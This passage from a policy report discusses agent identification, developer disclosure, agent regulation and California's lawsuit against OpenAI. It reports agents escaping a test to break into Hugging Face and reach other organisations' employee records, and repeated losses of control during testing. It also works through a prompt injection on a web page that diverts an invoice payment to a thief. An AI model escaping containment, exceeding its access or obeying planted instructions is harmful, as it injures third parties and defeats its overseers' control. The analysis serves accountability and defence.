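If an agent handles someone's shopping, letters and medical questions, a log of its activity records much of that person's life. Governments and AI companies could use the log for surveillance. Loss of anonymity could also deter whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues add that thieves could use leaked records to learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites those agents visit, then plant prompt injections there.

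Some of this risk is avoidable. An investigator studying general trends needs only totals, and one studying a fault may need individual records without names. Only an investigator pursuing a particular user needs that user's identity, and Chan and colleagues suggest requiring a compelling reason or an independent adjudicator's approval in such cases. American financial regulators already follow a similar principle by collecting identifying information on traders above a certain volume.

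The objection is strong against identifying every agent that reads a web page but much weaker for payments, because a bank already has to know its customers and learns little more from knowing that a customer's agent sent the request. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments in settings such as financial transactions, and would still allow agents without an ID, perhaps with lower limits on their use.

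Agent IDs are more useful for settling disputes between honest parties than for catching criminals. A criminal running an open-weight model on a private computer won't volunteer an ID, so a voluntary scheme would mostly identify honest users. A bank could refuse payments from unidentified agents, but it would need to tell an agent from a person. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments on their machines, but not a single agent on a laptop.

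### What developers disclose

Current practice is far from these proposals. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public survey of agent products, covered 67 systems available in 2024. Only 19.4% had a published safety policy, and 9% had public information on safety tests by outsiders. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

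| What the developer made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Stable technical details that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| A digital signature on each web request | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the one agent that signs its requests. Six others identify to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, and the company Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

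Some developers object to identifying their agents. Perplexity argues that its assistant works like a human assistant when it fetches a page for a user, and that websites' restrictions on automated visitors therefore shouldn't apply to it. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity's comparison is reasonable when someone wants to read one page, but less convincing when the agent buys things, since a shop has good reasons to know who is responsible for an order.

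These counts understate what developers do, because Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the products. Only four developers sent substantive comments. The figures are also nearly a year old. Comparing the two editions doesn't establish a trend, because the second used stricter criteria and left out many small and academic projects. Still, an outsider harmed by an agent also has to rely on public information, and 135 of the 240 safety-related entries had no public information.

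### Which rules apply now

Four sets of rules and guidance cover much of this ground, but only two of them bind anyone.

| Rules | Developer | Deployer | User | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makes clear to people that they are dealing with an AI; reports serious incidents with the most powerful models | Supervises high-risk systems and keeps their logs | No duties in private use | Yes |
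| Singapore's framework for agents | Covered if it also deploys agents | Limits risks in advance, makes people accountable, adds technical controls | Uses the agent responsibly, with the deployer's help | No |
| NIST's work on agents | Can adopt the guidance | Can adopt the guidance | None | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Reports critical safety incidents | None | None | Yes |

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties it imposes depend on the model's power and on what the system does. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires developers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI. Chan and colleagues point out that people may know they are interacting with an AI without knowing which one. A supplier who receives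 the invoice agent's email would learn that software wrote it, but might not learn whose software it was.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers must build in automatic logging, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise the system. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring. Paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the logging duty wouldn't apply to the firm's agent whichever date is used.

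Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but deployers remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even if they bought the agents from someone else.

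Singapore's ministers were considering further measures in October (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*; CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). That month the government released a kit for testing an agent's tools, data access and decisions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). In November a member of parliament raised the idea of a national digital identity infrastructure. The government replied that it was working with industry and other countries on standards for agents (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

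In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for evidence on securing agents, and the next month it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Part of the initiative's work is on how agents identify themselves and prove what their owners have authorised. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a contract can make it compulsory, and a court might treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

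Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act defines these incidents narrowly. They include loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty to report might therefore not cover an agent that breaks into a company and reads its data, and it certainly would not cover an invoice agent that pays a thief.

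### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also used older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two legal theories.

The first legal theory is public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers a community or a large number of people. California governments have used it against makers of lead paint. The theory suits cases about agents because the people at risk don't need a contract with OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI's agents reached employee records at other organisations, including names, addresses and birth dates. Those employees may never have used an OpenAI product.

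The second theory is unfair competition. California law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI stop the dangerous practices, give up profits from them, restore money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted each of a million misled customers in the same way, it would be $5 billion.

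Much of the complaint is still allegation, and no court has ruled on it. The parties agree that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that this was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents could range from blocked attempts to serious break-ins, so the count does not yet measure harm.

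OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It pointed out that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general.

METR found similar incidents at four companies, which supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread. But the suit is about the precautions OpenAI took and what it told the public, and other companies' problems don't settle either question. OpenAI's claim may even help the state, because if every major lab had identified the danger before July, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI would do better to show that its precautions were at least as strong as those of careful competitors.

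A coalition of 15 other states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A California victory would put pressure on developers but might not compensate Hugging Face for rebuilding its machines. Restitution under the unfair competition law generally returns money a defendant obtained from its victims, and OpenAI obtained none from Hugging Face.

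### Who should pay for the wrong invoice

Suppose the invoice agent looks up the paper supplier's website before paying an £1,800 bill. A thief has hidden an instruction in the page, and the agent sends the money to the thief's account. The thief ought to repay it but has disappeared. The supplier is still owed £1,800, so the firm normally has to pay again. Whether it can recover the money from anyone else depends on who is legally liable for the loss.

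The case for holding the developer liable is that it trained the model, sees attacks on all its customers and can spread the cost of losses through its prices. The firm using the agent can't retrain the model or inspect it closely. However, the developer may not know that the firm connected its agent to a bank account. Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem in products that let businesses build their own agents, where the platform can't foresee every use and the business can't see how the underlying model works. If developers had to cover every loss, they might refuse to sell agents that can make payments.

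Supporters of making the deployer pay can point out that the firm chose to give the agent access to its bank account and benefits from the saved work. The firm can also take the cheapest precautions, such as keeping a list of approved accounts. Singapore's framework tends toward this approach. But a small firm can't judge how well a model resists prompt injection, especially when most developers publish no test results.

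Holding the user liable is hardest to justify when the user is an employee. The clerk didn't choose the agent and couldn't see the hidden text. Even if the clerk approved the action, that is weak evidence of fault, because people in Anthropic's experiment rarely noticed a dangerous command. Liability is more reasonable for someone who runs a personal agent and switches off its warnings, but that person is also acting as the deployer.

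Putting the whole loss on one party can also remove the other's reason to be careful. Suppose 10,000 firms use the agent and each loses an average of £200 a year to such attacks, or £2 million in total. The developer could spend £500,000 to halve the losses, saving £1 million. Each firm could then prevent most of its remaining £100 loss by spending £50 a year phoning suppliers to confirm new account numbers. Each precaution would save more than it costs. But if the firms bear all the losses, the developer benefits from its improvement only when customers notice and reward it. If the developer bears them all, the firms have little reason to phone.

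It therefore makes sense to divide the loss according to who controlled the safeguard that failed:

| What happened | Who should bear most of the loss |
|---|---|
| The firm let the agent pay any account, against the developer's clear warning | The firm |
| The developer advertised the agent as safe for unattended payments from web pages | The developer |
| The firm set a rule against new accounts, and the developer's harness failed to enforce it | The developer |
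| The clerk approved a request that clearly showed the changed account number | The firm, as the clerk's employer |
| The approval request hid the change | Whoever designed the request |
| The supplier knew its website had been hacked and left the page up | The supplier, at least in part |

This division requires an investigation in every case, and a dispute over £1,800 can easily cost more than that. For small losses, a fixed rule or insurance would be cheaper. The new EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let injured people claim without proving that the maker was careless. But they cover only individuals' injuries, damaged property and lost data, so the firm couldn't use them to recover its £1,800.

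If the agent had drained a stranger's account instead of the firm's, the stranger should be able to claim from the firm, which chose to use the agent, without having to sort out these arguments first. The firm could then recover what it can from the developer. The developer may hold the only record of what the agent read. If it has agreed to keep that record and can't or won't produce it, a court should be willing to assume that it would have helped the firm.
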